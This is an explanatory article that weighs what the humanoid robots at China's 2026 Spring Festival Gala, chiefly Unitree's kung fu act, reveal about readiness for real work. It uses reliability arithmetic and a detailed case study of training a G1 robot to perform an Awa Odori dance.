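# What the 2026 Spring Festival Gala robots show about Chinese humanoids at work

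## What a stage asks of a humanoid and what a job asks

A humanoid robot has a human-like upper body and two arms, and moves on legs or wheels. On 16 February 2026, humanoids from four Chinese companies (Unitree, Galbot, MagicLab and Noetix) performed in the Spring Festival Gala, the Lunar New Year broadcast that draws China's largest television audience. The previous year's robots had moved rather hesitantly, Cheng (2026) recalled in *Humanoid robots steal show at festival gala*. The 2026 robots sprinted, changed formation mid-stride and completed whole martial arts sequences. Unitree's kung fu routine was the most talked about.

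Seventeen days after the gala, Premier Li presented the government's plans for the year to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. In *Report on the Work of the Government*, Li (2026) named embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body, among the industries of the future for which the state will raise funding and share risk. Li also promised faster use of "new-generation intelligent terminals", which include robots, AI phones and connected cars (China Daily, 2026). In the same month, the Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia (CNA) reported from Hangzhou, Unitree's home city, and asked how close we are to robots that work in factories and help at home.

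That question is still open. *Training Initiative for Humanoid Robots, Embodied Intelligence* (Tang, 2026) reports that in June the industry ministry and the commission that oversees state-owned companies set a target of 10,000 humanoids in commercial use, in more than 100 "high-value" applications, by the end of 2026. At the end of August, CNA's *China’s robots are leaving the exhibition floor. Now comes the hard part* (2026) still described turning ever more capable machines into viable businesses as a major test.

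CNA's question is about what a robot can do on an ordinary workday when a part is in the wrong place. Some observers think a rehearsed routine can contribute quite a lot to an answer. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2026), calls the show "a prime-time industrial signal", and Dao Insights' *Humanoid robots lead the show at China’s Spring Festival Gala* describes "a shift from gimmick to capability". Both may well be right, but the signal concerns what Beijing wants to build, and the capability shown is that of performing a rehearsed routine.

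### Body, cerebellum and brain

Chinese officials and engineers describe a humanoid in anatomical terms. In its 2023 guidelines, the industry ministry called for breakthroughs in the "brain", the "cerebellum" and the "limbs", according to TechNode's *China sets ambitious plans to mass produce humanoid robots by 2025* (2023).

The limbs are the robot's body: its frame, joint motors, and hands or grippers. The World Internet Conference's *Applications and Development Prospects of Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes legged humanoids as machines that specialise in leg movement and use their hands mainly for balance. It describes wheeled humanoids as having robotic arms and dexterous hands on a rolling base, and says only "general-purpose" humanoids combine two legs with two working hands. A wheeled robot at a workbench therefore has little need for the balancing skill that made the gala famous,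 because its wide base seldom tips over. A legged robot can be superb at balancing and still have only fists for hands.

The cerebellum is the industry's word for motion control, the software that adjusts the joints many times a second to move the robot and keep it balanced. Engineers can write the body's mechanics as equations and compute each movement from them, using rules such as the zero-moment point, which requires the point where the ground effectively pushes back on the robot to stay within the area under its feet. Or they can train a controller by having it imitate people or by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and earns a reward for results closer to the goal. According to the World Internet Conference, the equations are complex and costly to develop, and training is quicker, but trained controllers need to cope better with conditions outside their training.

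The brain, the layer above motion control, decides what to do next, including which object is the right one, which step follows, and what to do if the tray is empty. In Google's SayCan system, a language model proposes which of the robot's trained skills would help with a request. A second program estimates how likely each skill is to succeed from the robot's current position, and the robot carries out the skill that rates well on both helpfulness and likelihood of success. Newer vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements.

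People in the trade use "brain" and "cerebellum" loosely. TechNode's summary of the ministry's guidelines places perception of the surroundings in the cerebellum, while the World Internet Conference account places it in the brain. State broadcaster CGTN's *How awesome are Chinese-made humanoid robots?* (2026) credited the gala robots with "cerebellum-like motion control". In The Daily Star's *China's Spring Festival Gala features humanoid robots*, robotics consultant Georg Stieler saw the same motion control as evidence of Unitree's focus on "brains", by which he meant software for fine motor tasks in factories. CGTN's term is better, because Stieler's treats a stage skill as a higher-level ability needed for factory work, without any new evidence.

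Progress in one layer may not bring progress in the other, because the two are trained differently. Developers can train locomotion in a simulator, as the Stanford researcher Fu Zipeng explains in Caixin's *China’s Humanoid Robot Boom Faces Reality Check* (2026), but manipulation (grasping, moving and fitting objects) depends on real-world data, which are scarce because somebody has to record them physically. At a "robot school" in Jinan, in eastern China, dozens of humanoids copy human engineers as they carry trays, fold clothes and take bottled water off shelves. Su Kairui, who heads the centre, says in the Hangzhou government's *Beyond spectacles, humanoid robots exploring wider applications* (2026) that the "ultimate goal" is for the robots to perceive and adapt to their surroundings as people do.

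### Who makes the decisions

The Hangzhou government's *Cyber kung fu show at Chinese New Year Gala* (2026) calls Unitree's act the world's first "fully autonomous" humanoid kung fu performance. Whether that is true depends on what the task was. The International Organization for Standardization's robotics vocabulary (ISO, 2021) defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". If the intended task is to run through a fixed sequence and stay upright, a robot that does so with nobody at the controls meets the definition.

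That is execution autonomy, in which the robot carries out a set sequence without a remote operator and corrects its balance and position on the way. Task autonomy means working out what to do in a situation nobody scripted. On video, both can look identical to teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. A robot carrying a tray along a corridor has execution autonomy if it steadies itself when the load shifts. It shows some task autonomy if it finds a trolley in its path and the usual shelf full, and still gets the tray to a sensible place. If a technician in the next room steers it around the trolley, it is being teleoperated.

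Both kinds of autonomy come in degrees. In a note to the definition, ISO explains that the degree can be judged for a given application, partly by the quality of the robot's decisions. The China Institute of Electronics' grading standard for humanoid intelligence has four dimensions and five levels, as China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025) reported. In *Chinese robot makers turn humanoid hype into useful work*, Tilton (2026) found experts at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August impressed by advances in dexterity and control, but reported that fully autonomous general-purpose robots were still years away.

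Teleoperation has legitimate uses. It is a common way to record demonstrations for training, and it may be the whole reason to use a robot in a place too dangerous for people. But it changes the economics, because an employer whose robot needs one operator all day still pays a worker and also pays for the robot.

### Measuring the work

Suppose a robot takes a part from a tray, presses it into a housing and sets the housing on a belt. Its success rate is the share of attempts that end correctly without human help. If the cycle time, which is how long the workstation takes for one repetition, is 60 seconds, the robot makes 480 attempts in an eight-hour shift. At a 98% success rate, nearly ten of them fail.

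How much those ten failures matter depends on what happens next. If the robot drops a cheap part and carries on, only that part is lost. If it freezes, a person has to correct, restart or replace it, which counts as an intervention. Hours between failures is the average working time from one failure to the next, which here is about 50 minutes if every botched attempt counts. A manufacturer that counts only broken machines could truthfully report several hundred hours for the same robot, so the number means little without a definition of failure.

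Buyers also compare a robot's output with a person's. According to Caixin, logistics robots from the Chinese company Robot Era sort parcels at about 70% of a human worker's efficiency, and the company thinks customers would buy in bulk at 90%. A slow robot can partly make up for its pace by working longer. At 30% of a person's pace, a robot running around the clock would do 7.2 hours' worth of human work a day, just short of one shift, before subtracting time for charging or repairs. Longer hours help in a warehouse where parcels can wait, but they help much less on an assembly line, where one slow station holds up all the others unless the factory buys a second robot to share the work.

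Percentages of this kind can measure different things. In The Star's *China’s robots step into real-world roles, from cleaning to directing traffic* (2026), a cleaner who works alongside a robot estimates that it handles about 30% of the workload. The cleaner still has to do the rest, and the figure doesn't measure how quickly the robot does its share.

### Two pieces of arithmetic

Most jobs are a series of steps, and small error rates compound across them. If a job has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 20 steps at 98% each, a robot completes the job only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), even though each step on its own looks excellent in a demonstration.

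| Success per step | Job of 5 steps | Job of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

To finish 99% of 20-step jobs, a robot would need about 99.95% on every step, or one slip in 2,000.

The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that the robot gets one try at each. But failures often come in clusters, because the light is bad or a gripper has worn down. More important, a robot may get a second try. If it notices every miss, the miss does no damage, and the second attempt has the same 98% chance, the failure rate per step drops from 2% to 0.04%, and the 20-step job succeeds about 99% of the time instead of 67%. So noticing and correcting mistakes can improve results more than steadier movement would, and this ability depends largely on the brain. A stage routine gives little evidence of it,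 because a dancer that misses a beat can't go back and repeat the move.

The other calculation estimates how high the failure rate could be for a robot that has not failed yet. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for q gives a value close to 3/n when n is reasonably large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, the true failure rate may therefore still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 10% after 30 clean runs and 1% after 300.

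The shortcut doesn't work for a single performance, because it gives an impossible failure rate of 300%. Under the exact formula, one clean run cannot rule out a failure rate of 95%. Rehearsals would count as trials too, if the company published all of them, including the falls. A large troupe adds some evidence, but its members share the same software and the same floor, so thirty robots in one show provide less evidence than thirty separate trials. A factory can accumulate trials much faster. Supporting the figure of one slip in 2,000 takes about 6,000 clean attempts at a step, and the workstation with the 60-second cycle completes that many in twelve and a half shifts. The attempts have to be at the real job, under its real conditions, because clean repetitions of a stage routine are evidence only about that routine.

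### Three questions for every case

Reliability is the first thing to check in any humanoid, at the gala or at a workbench. Measuring it requires counting the robot's attempts, its failures, and the times a person had to step in.

A robot's dexterity depends on the objects it handles as much as on its hands. *Exit Stage Left* (The World of Chinese, 2026) gives a first-hand account of a wheeled Galbot robot in a Beijing convenience store that fetches drinks from the fridge and pulls sausages from a warming oven, but has trouble with a bag of crisps. A foil bag changes shape when a gripper closes on it, so a high success rate with bottles, which keep their shape, would not predict how well the robot handles bags.

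Cheng reports a surge in holiday robot rentals after the gala, which shows that people will pay for robots as entertainment. As for work, Caixin reports that Wang Qian, who runs the robot maker X Square Robot, believes no developer has yet built a robot that brings its customer a positive return in any single application. Wang has a reason to criticize rivals, but the claim is easier to believe because it also covers X Square's own robots. Caixin adds that factories have removed many robots because they performed too poorly. Even 10,000 humanoids in commercial use would not settle whether customers find them worth paying for. One of the two bodies behind that target oversees the state-owned companies, and Li wants those companies to take the lead in opening up places where new technology can be used, so some of them may take robots mainly to please the government. A customer that tried a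 few robots at its own expense and then ordered more would be better evidence.

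## Unitree's kung fu routine at the gala

Unitree's act was called WuBOT, after *wu*, the Chinese word for martial arts. Twenty-four of the company's G1 robots performed with students, some of them children, from the Tagou Martial Arts School in Henan province. The G1 is a legged humanoid that weighs about 35 kg and can operate for about two hours at a stretch, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree founder expects up to 20,000 humanoid robot shipments this year* (2026).

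Unitree Robotics' press release *Kung Fu Meets Spring* (2026) lists several of the stunts as world firsts. The robots vaulted over a series of tables, flipped repeatedly off one leg, took two steps up a wall before a backflip, and did seven and a half turns of the airflare, a breakdancing spin on the hands. They also swung nunchucks, sparred with the students using staffs, and performed drunken boxing, a style that imitates a drunk's swaying and falling. Another Unitree humanoid, the H2, closed the act with a sword routine.

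The previous year's act was much tamer. In January 2025, 16 Unitree robots in floral vests twirled red handkerchiefs in time with human dancers. They changed formation at a slow walk, and people had to help them off the stage, according to CGTN (2026). In 2026 the robots ran between formations at up to four metres per second.

Part of that difference probably comes from the choice of robot. The 2025 dancers were full-size H1s, according to TechNode's *Unitree Robotics humanoid robots steal the show* (2025). A small, light robot is easier to flip and lands with less force. Unitree had launched the G1 in May 2024, so it already had a more acrobatic robot when the H1s danced. The software clearly improved too, but comparing the two broadcasts somewhat overstates the year's progress.

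### The other three companies

Robots from MagicLab and Noetix also performed. MagicLab's Z1 did a 360-degree spin called the Thomas 360 while an older model waved, according to TechNode's *Humanoid robots take center stage at 2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026), and six of the company's robots later danced with pop singers. Noetix put a lifelike replica of the actress Cai Ming and four robots with legs in a comedy sketch of about 12 minutes. The sketch included backflips and side flips in a stage area of 12 square metres.

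Galbot's main appearance was in a short film shown during the gala, in which its robot folds clothes, picks up broken glass, skewers sausages and takes goods off a shelf. Xinhua's *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026) says it also cracks walnuts, but this seems to be a mistranslation. *从春晚机器人展望未来智能生活* (Chen, Yang and Ma, 2026), a set of interviews for the newspaper Global Times, says the robot rolls the walnuts in its palm. Rolling them is a better test of dexterity than cracking them, because several fingers have to keep shifting their grip on two uneven objects.

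Wang He, Galbot's founder, says the robot used neither pre-recorded movements nor remote control, and notes that glass never breaks the same way twice. If he is right, the film is closer to real work than anything in the kung fu act. But a film can show the best of many takes, and nobody can work out a success rate without knowing how many there were. Wang He also concedes, in CCTV+'s *China-Spring Festival Gala/Humanoid Robot* (2026), that the many-jointed hands Galbot built for the gala far exceed what its customers need now, since simple clamps or suction cups are often enough.

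### Three months of preparation

A robot act at the gala is an expensive advertisement. Caixin Global's *China's robot makers rush to clinch Spring Festival Gala spotlight* (2026) puts the entry fee at more than 100 million yuan, some of it possibly paid in shares. A company that has spent that much has a strong reason to choose reliable moves and rehearse them thoroughly.

Unitree started work on the routine in November. In an interview on the night of the show, which appears in Cheng's *After this year's gala spectacle, where is Unitree Robotics headed?*, founder Wang Xingxing said the team and the gala's directors collected martial arts techniques from around the world, had the robots learn them, and picked several dozen of the best. According to another version of the interview, Deep News' *Conversation with Wang Xingxing* (2026), choosing the moves, choreographing them and working out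 the timing took from November through January.

The robots learned by motion tracking, in which a controller practises reproducing a reference movement while keeping the robot balanced. At first a robot could take only one step up the wall before its flip, but Wang's team kept optimizing until it could take two. Staffs and nunchucks posed a different problem because they pull on the robot's arm as they swing. A Unitree engineer told Chen and colleagues that the team had added physical models of the weapons to the simulator, where the robots learned, through reinforcement learning, to sense what a weapon was doing and adjust their joint forces.

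For the highest flips, custom-built launchers threw the robots two to three metres up, and the robots had to turn in the air and land. The February flips are therefore better evidence of control in the air and on landing than of leg power. The hardware has improved quickly since then. According to Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026), Unitree unveiled a new humanoid in August that jumps two metres straight from the ground, about 30 centimetres above the human record.

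Unitree ran hundreds of millions of attempts at the flip in simulation before trying it on a real robot. CGTN (2026) calls these "simulation tests", while Geopolitechs' *Kung Fu Robot at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026), which translates the same interview differently, calls them "training iterations". The second is more likely to be right. A controller in training fails nearly every time at first and then improves, so the number shows only how much practice it had. It would be excellent evidence of reliability, at least in the simulator, if the attempts had been tests of a finished controller.

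Lian Yingying of Unitree said the team then adjusted each movement to match the music and the human performers, in places to a tenth of a second. A robot running at four metres per second covers 40 centimetres in that time, a large error when a child is swinging a staff nearby.

During the staff fight, a robot collapses as if drunk, then springs back to its feet. Chi Yuhan, who directed the gala's technical arts team, said the idea came from a robot falling in rehearsal, according to Deep News' *Innovations Behind the Spring Festival Gala's Robot Performers Unveiled by Founder* (2026).

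### How the robots kept their places

A robot rarely lands a flip exactly where the choreographer wanted, and the errors add up. Suppose each move leaves it five centimetres off in a random direction. After ten moves, it will typically be about 16 centimetres from its mark (5 × √10), or half a metre if the errors are all in the same direction. With two dozen robots on one stage, that is enough for a collision.

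The robot estimates its position in two ways. Proprioception, or body sensing, uses the robot's joint angles and accelerations to estimate how far it has moved since the last moment. This works during a flip, but small errors accumulate. Lidar uses laser light to measure distances to surrounding surfaces. It can correct the accumulated errors because its position estimate doesn't depend on the robot's earlier movements, but the view changes so quickly during a somersault that the software can lose track.

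Unitree uses an AI model to combine the body data with the lidar's measurements, hundreds of times per second according to the company. Even at 200 updates per second, a robot running at full speed moves only two centimetres between updates. The lidar on the G1s had 128 scanning lines, according to Bo (2026) in *宇树科技:Unitree G1涉及灵巧手、128线3D激光雷达等技术*.

A robot that detects it is 16 centimetres out of place needs to correct its position, preferably without interrupting its routine. Unitree fine-tuned general-purpose controllers it had already trained so that the robots could shift position while performing. For the runs between formations, it used a separate trained model that follows a moving target position, according to Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves* (2026), which draws on Unitree's technical blog.

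Unitree used a central system it calls cluster control to arrange the moves, design the formations and coordinate the robots during the show. The company says the system kept them synchronized to within milliseconds. It seems that the central system set where each robot should be and when, and that each robot used its own sensors and controller to get there.

### What "fully autonomous" covers

In its press release, Unitree claims a "fully autonomous" first only for a group of humanoids performing martial arts while quickly changing places. It is easier to be first in such a narrow category. The word "autonomous" is also fair if it means autonomy in executing the routine. According to Unitree, nobody steered the robots, and they corrected their own balance and position as they moved.

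The robots were following a fixed script, though. In The Irish Times' *China's robots can dance. What else can they do?* (2026), the consultant Georg Stieler says they had trained for the routine "hundreds or thousands of times" and that nobody could simply have told them to change direction. He describes the method as imitation learning plus a controller for balance, with very little perception of the environment. The robots used lidar to locate themselves on the stage, which is different from recognizing that a student had dropped a staff and deciding what to do about it.

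Geopolitechs raises the possibility of remote control, without offering evidence that Unitree used it. Remote control would be an odd way to run this act, because 24 operators would have to keep 24 running robots in step, which a computer can do far better. But a central computer coordinated the robots, so "autonomous" describes the troupe as a whole better than it describes any one robot.

Like the previous year's robots, the 2026 robots followed a program, but they could now return to it after being disrupted. CGTN overstates this advance as proof that the industry has moved from pre-programmed "puppets" to autonomous machines.

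### What one clean show can tell us

The Irish Times reports that no robot fell over. If that means none of the 24 G1s failed, each robot could still have a failure rate of up to about 12% per show, at 95% confidence. At that rate, nearly three robots would fail in an average show. The real limit is somewhat higher, because robots running the same software on the same floor are not independent trials.

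The true rate was probably far lower. Unitree had watched months of rehearsals and, with so much at stake, was unlikely to go on live television expecting three failures. For a 95% chance of a show without failures, it needed each robot's failure rate to be about 0.2%. Liu Shaoshan, who heads an embodied AI centre in Shenzhen, told Chen and colleagues that companies can raise a performance's success rate through a controlled environment and repeated tuning.

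Even a 0.2% failure rate per routine would be less impressive at work than on stage. Assuming the routine lasts five minutes, an eight-hour shift is 96 times as long. At the same failure rate, about 17% of the robots, or four of the 24, would fail at least once per shift. Ordinary work is much gentler than backflips, so a robot at work might do better, but it would also face situations nobody had rehearsed.

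The drunken fall makes the count less certain. CnTechPost reports that viewers argued over whether it was an accident. Wang replied that it was part of the storyline, and Chi's story about the rehearsal supports him. But a scripted fall makes a real one harder to spot, since an unplanned stumble in a drunken boxing scene would look like acting. If one of the 24 robots had really failed, the upper limit would rise from about 12% to about 18%.

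The Daily Star treats the falls as a demonstration of fault recovery, the ability of a robot to get up by itself after falling. That would be valuable in a factory because nobody would have to go over and stand the robot up. But a robot that falls on cue lands in a position it has practised getting up from, while one that trips over a pallet may end up on its side with an arm trapped under it.

### The comfort-zone objection

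Unitree has always said the show was about more than entertainment. Wang calls the technology behind it "very practical" and argues that robots have to move well before they can work. Zhong Xinlong, of a research institute for China's electronics and information industry, told Chen and colleagues that the act was essentially a high-intensity "road test" for industry, emergency response and public safety.

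Geopolitechs cites an industry observer who counters that the gala may be the perfect "comfort zone" for embodied AI. The stage is flat and grips well, the air is still, the lights are set in advance, and everyone moves to musical cues. Factories, homes and fields have clutter, uneven ground, weather and, above all, surprises. In *Has China already secured its ticket to the era of widespread robotics?*, Hong Liu (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, is more favourable, crediting the robots with a leap in engineering maturity, but also sees a gap between a controlled stage and open settings.

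CGTN presents the same stage as the ultimate stress test, with moving props, hundreds of dancers, unpredictable lighting and no chance to start over. This is partly fair, since the robots had one attempt in front of an enormous audience, and Wang points out that the act went beyond flat ground. The lighting is a poor argument for either side, because lidar supplies its own light. The props and dancers moved as rehearsed, so the act was a weaker test than a road test on an unfamiliar road.

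CnTechPost reports that in early February a Unitree G1 took more than 130,000 steps across snowfields in Xinjiang at −47.4°C, using satellite navigation to trace a giant Winter Olympics emblem. This is better evidence of durability than the gala, though only for walking. At two steps a second the walk would take 18 hours, so somebody presumably had to recharge or swap the two-hour battery several times.

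Wang himself describes limits close to those in the objection. Cheng reports that Wang said on the night of the gala that a robot programmed for one environment can operate well there, but that Unitree can't write a separate program for every home. Unitree has promoted humanoids in factories since 2024 but hasn't reached mass deployment, because their efficiency there is measured against that of people. Wang expects solid results in 2026 or 2027 from guided tours and fairly fixed industrial settings, which are the workplaces most like a stage.

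### Which skills would carry over

The comfort-zone objection is right about the show as a whole, but it is weaker against some parts of Unitree's case than others. CGTN and a written reply from Unitree that the Hangzhou government published describe several separate skills, each with its own supposed use at work.

Wang reasons that robots which stay upright through martial arts will be even more stable in ordinary use, and so safe to work beside people. The inference about balance is reasonable for legged robots, because a controller that can absorb a hard landing has force and speed to spare when somebody bumps into the robot. It is weaker for conditions unlike those on stage, such as an oily floor or a half-full crate whose contents slide about. Concluding that the robots are safe beside people takes a further step, because a visitor to a factory doesn't know, as the students did, where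 each robot will be and when.

The claim about localization after impact is probably the most solid. Any mobile robot needs to know where it is, position errors build up in a warehouse just as they do on a stage, and a lidar has plenty of walls and racks to measure. The new feature at the gala was keeping track of position through somersaults. A robot carrying boxes doesn't need to somersault, so it would benefit mostly after a slip or a collision. Knowing its position on the floor to within a few centimetres also doesn't help a robot put a screw in a hole.

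Unitree says it can adapt the formation software for real-time scheduling in a warehouse, and CGTN also lists inspection, sorting and assembly-line coordination as uses. Keeping dozens of machines connected and synchronized is useful in all of these. Gadget Review's *Humanoid Robots Perform Perfectly Synchronized Lunar New Year Performance in China* (2026) describes more than 40 Unitree robots spelling out New Year greetings after the gala, so the system at least works for more than one set of formations. But the planners knew every robot's route in advance at the gala, so it didn't test the hard part of warehouse scheduling, which is making a new plan when orders arrive, a robot runs late or a person is standing in the aisle. The software also has little to do with humanoids, since it would be just as useful for carts.

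According to CGTN, the table vaults showed that the robots could judge their position relative to an obstacle at speed, an ability it considers relevant to stocking shelves, moving through tight spaces and climbing stairs. But if the tables always stood on the same marks, a robot could have cleared them by tracking only its own position, without detecting the tables. Moving one table half a metre before the show, without changing the program, would have shown whether the robots were detecting them. Of CGTN's three examples, the vaults are most relevant to climbing stairs, because stairs stay in place and climbing them tests the legs, while stocking shelves depends mostly on hands.

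In the staff fights, students pushed and pulled on staffs that the robots were holding, and the robots kept their grip. The force probably varied from pull to pull, so this part of the act supports Unitree's claim that its robots can cope with disturbances from people. CGTN extends the claim to precision assembly, but experts differ on this. According to Ngo (2026), in *China's humanoid robots leap from stumbles to kung fu flips*, Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, thinks the flips and weapon handling show strong potential for physically demanding jobs that need delicate use of tools. Su adds that the robots must still prove reliable around people. Stieler says dexterity is progressing more slowly than locomotion. Liu Shaoshan thinks progress on hands will determine how useful the robots are, because most of the value of human work comes from hands. HeDoes not expect robots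 to become useful until touch, force control and decision-making work together reliably and cheaply.

Stieler and Liu Shaoshan have the stronger argument. A staff is easy to hold because it is rigid, it has the same shape every night, and Unitree had modelled it in the simulator beforehand. A firm grip anywhere along its length will work. Fitting a part into a housing requires the correct grip and angle, and some way of feeling that the part has jammed. None of the 24 robots had to do anything like that.

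## How a dance is put on a robot, step by step

Unitree has described its gala training only in outline, but *From Festival Video to the Stage* (Shehata, 2026) documents in much more detail how the same model of robot, a G1, learned a gentler dance at the Tokyo company Arithmer. The dance was a 43-second routine of Awa Odori, a Japanese festival dance from Tokushima. Shehata trained eleven versions of the controller on one consumer graphics card, tried each on the real robot and recorded what went wrong.

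Awa Odori has no flips, but it is still hard for a robot to perform. Dancers hold their arms overhead for long stretches, which raises the centre of mass, and they keep shifting onto one leg. Over 43 seconds without a pause, small errors can build up until the robot falls.

### From a video to joint angles

The source was an ordinary instructional video of a professional dancer, shot with a single camera. A program called PromptHMR estimated the dancer's three-dimensional pose in each of the video's 1,032 frames. This works only if the body is clearly visible. In a clip of the men's version of the dance, parts of the body disappeared from view and the tracking failed, so Shehata set that version aside.

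A human pose doesn't fit a G1, because the robot has different proportions and fewer joints. A second program, GMR, adapts the pose to the robot in a step called retargeting. It looks for angles for the robot's 29 joints (six in each leg, three in the waist and seven in each arm) that bring it close to the dancer's pose, keep its feet on the ground and stay within the joints' limits. The result looks right, but retargeting uses only geometry and ignores balance, so a G1 that only played back these angles would probably fall over.

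Shehata stored the retargeted dance as a plain table with one row per frame. Each row has 36 numbers: three for the robot's position, four for its orientation and 29 for its joints. Short scripts were enough to edit the choreography in this form. Another script converted the dance from 24 frames per second to 50, the controller's rate.

### Practice in 2,048 simulations

The controller is a small neural network. Fifty times a second, it takes in 160 numbers about the robot's state and the movement it should be making, and puts out a target angle for each of the 29 joints. The motors then pull each joint towards its target like a damped spring:

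torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed

Training uses motion tracking. In the simulator, 2,048 copies of the G1 practise at once, each starting from a random point in the dance and continuing for up to ten seconds. An attempt ends early if the robot's body, hands or feet stray too far from the reference motion. The copies practise passages with many failures more often.

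At each step, the robot earns a reward for resembling the reference movement. Two terms of the reward concern where the body as a whole is and which way it faces. Four more compare the positions, orientations, speeds and rotation speeds of the individual body parts. Terms like these usually have the form

reward = w × exp(−e²/σ²)

where e is the error, σ sets how much error is tolerable, and w is the weight of the term. For the positions of the body parts, σ is 0.3 metres. A robot whose parts are all 10 cm out of place therefore gets 89% of that term, at 30 cm it gets 37%, and at 60 cm less than 2%. The curve is forgiving close to the reference, so the network can depart a little from the dancer's pose wherever an exact copy would mean falling over. There are also penalties for jerky commands, for joints close to their limits, and for contact by parts of the body that shouldn't touch anything.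 A perfect ten-second attempt would earn 50 points, and the best versions averaged nearly 45.

Shehata's first training run had about 30,000 rounds, with 24 steps per robot in each. Across all the robots, that makes nearly 1.5 billion steps, or about eleven months of continuous dancing. The graphics card got through them in roughly nine hours.

All this practice uses a simulated body and floor, which never match the real ones exactly. To prepare the controller for a real robot, Shehata varied their properties at random. Floor friction ranged from 0.3 (slippery) to 1.2 (very grippy). The mass of each body part varied by up to 15% either way, and the stiffness and damping of the motors by up to 20%. The centre of mass shifted by up to 8 cm in each direction. The simulator also pushed the robot every three to six seconds. A controller that stays upright through these changes and pushes has a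 fair chance of working on a real robot.

Too much variation can make the controller worse, though. An early attempt at version 2 let the zero positions of the joints vary by up to 0.05 radians, or about three degrees, and also changed how the centre of mass varied. The controller performed worse, and Shehata discarded it. The next attempt lowered the limit for the joints to 0.02 radians.

In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) also found that varying friction, mass and motor settings in simulation made a real G1 steadier. Their robot completed a dance of more than two minutes.

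### Moving the controller onto the robot

The export step packs the finished network into a file with 11 settings, including the stiffness and damping of each joint, the starting pose and the length of the dance. The robot's onboard computer loads the file, and an operator uses a gamepad to switch between the dance and a separate walking controller. Switching also changes the motors' stiffness, because the dance controller needs soft joints to balance and the walking controller needs stiff ones.

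Some exported controllers danced very well in simulation but made the physical robot tremble, veer and fall. No error message appeared, and exporting the same network again made the robot unstable in a different way. Random variation from training had leaked into the settings file, so the robot applied the wrong settings to its body even though the network was correct. Shehata changed the export program to prevent this, and wrote one tool that detects a corrupted file and another that repairs it without retraining.

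This kind of fault would be a bigger concern in a factory than in a theatre. The software accepts the corrupted file as valid, so the only symptom is a malfunctioning robot, and an update could suddenly make a reliable machine unreliable.

### Eleven versions

Shehata meant to change one thing in each version, so that any improvement would have an obvious cause.

| Version | Main change | Outcome on the real robot |
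|---|---|---|
| 1 | First training on the full dance | Fell after about ten seconds |
| 2 | Corrected random variation | Finished twice on a foam mat, with a person steadying it |
| 3 | Simulated drift in the position estimate | Danced for 22 seconds on a hard floor without a rope, but fell in one-legged passages |
| 4 | Smaller leg movements | Finished, but looked unstable |
| 5 | Smaller leg movements, on the spot | Finished three times in a row, but fell at the abrupt ending |
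| 6 | New, calm ending | Finished all 46 seconds and switched to the walking controller |
| 7 | Weight of new hands included in training | Passed a test under a crane and moved on to the open floor |
| 8 | Dance looped to ten minutes | Danced for several minutes, with a worse stance towards the end |
| 9 | Tighter loop | Drifted less |
| 10 | Continuous loop, more room around the raised hands | Danced for 9.7 minutes without a break |
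| 11 | Continuous loop rebuilt from version 6 | Also danced for 9.7 minutes |

Version 3 dealt with drift. Simulators usually add random jitter to a robot's sensor readings, and jitter averages out, so the network learns to trust its estimated position. On a real robot, the estimate can be wrong in the same direction for a long time. The controller then moves sideways to correct an error that doesn't exist, and may fall in the process. Shehata therefore gave each simulated attempt a constant position error of up to 15 cm, along with similar errors in orientation and speed. The network learned to rely less on the estimate. Its average reward fell from 40 to 35, because it no longer kept its place so well in simulation, but it was the first version to dance for any length of time without support. (Unitree's robots at the gala had the same problem and used lidar to correct the estimate.)

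The evidence for this fix is weaker than it looks because versions 2 and 3 were tested under different conditions. Version 2 danced on foam with a person steadying it, while version 3 danced on a hard floor without help. Shehata also turned off the drift training after version 3 and left it off. Later versions started from version 3's network and may have kept some of what it had learned, but nobody can tell how much.

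The biggest improvement came from changing the dance. For versions 4 and 5, Shehata scaled the leg movements down, to as little as 30% of their original size, but kept the arm movements unchanged because they make Awa Odori recognisable. In version 5 the robot also stayed on the spot, and it completed the routine three times in a row. Both versions also dropped the drift training, so the smaller steps may not account for all of the improvement.

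The ending needed an edit too. The video stops abruptly, so the walking controller, which holds the joints much more stiffly, had to take over while the robot was still moving, and the robot fell. In version 6, the robot finishes by standing still in its opening pose, which made the handover easy and let Shehata loop the dance. Each of these edits took a script of about ten lines and roughly two hours of further training.

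Making the task easier is fine for a show. A factory can do something similar by moving its trays and fixtures to suit the robot, but it can't accept partly tightened screws.

### How reliable the dance became

Three completions in a row are a good result after so many falls, but the sample is small. Even with no failures in three attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Shehata acknowledges this and reports visible changes in behaviour rather than success rates.

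The results in the trial log also depend on how falls and completions are defined. The log lists no falls for versions 3 and 5, although version 3 fell in the one-legged passages and a person had to catch version 5 at the end. It counts the two runs in which version 2 was steadied by hand as full completions.

In simulation, the long versions completed 99.7% of their ten-second attempts. A 9.7-minute dance is about 58 times as long, so if failures were independent, the robot would complete it about 84% of the time (0.997⁵⁸). This is only a rough guide, because most of the simulated failures were a hand or foot straying too far from the reference, which needn't lead to a fall, and the simulator was pushing the robot as it danced.

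The real robot completed the long dance, and in October Shehata recorded it doing so without a safety line. It occasionally lost its balance and recovered at once. Each recovery left it a few centimetres further back, and it finished about 1.5 metres behind its starting point. The robot had drifted less with the same controller three months earlier. Shehata suspects a change in the calibration of the joints or the motion sensor but hasn't confirmed it. Drifting that far would take a robot well out of reach of a workbench, though it may not matter on an empty stage.

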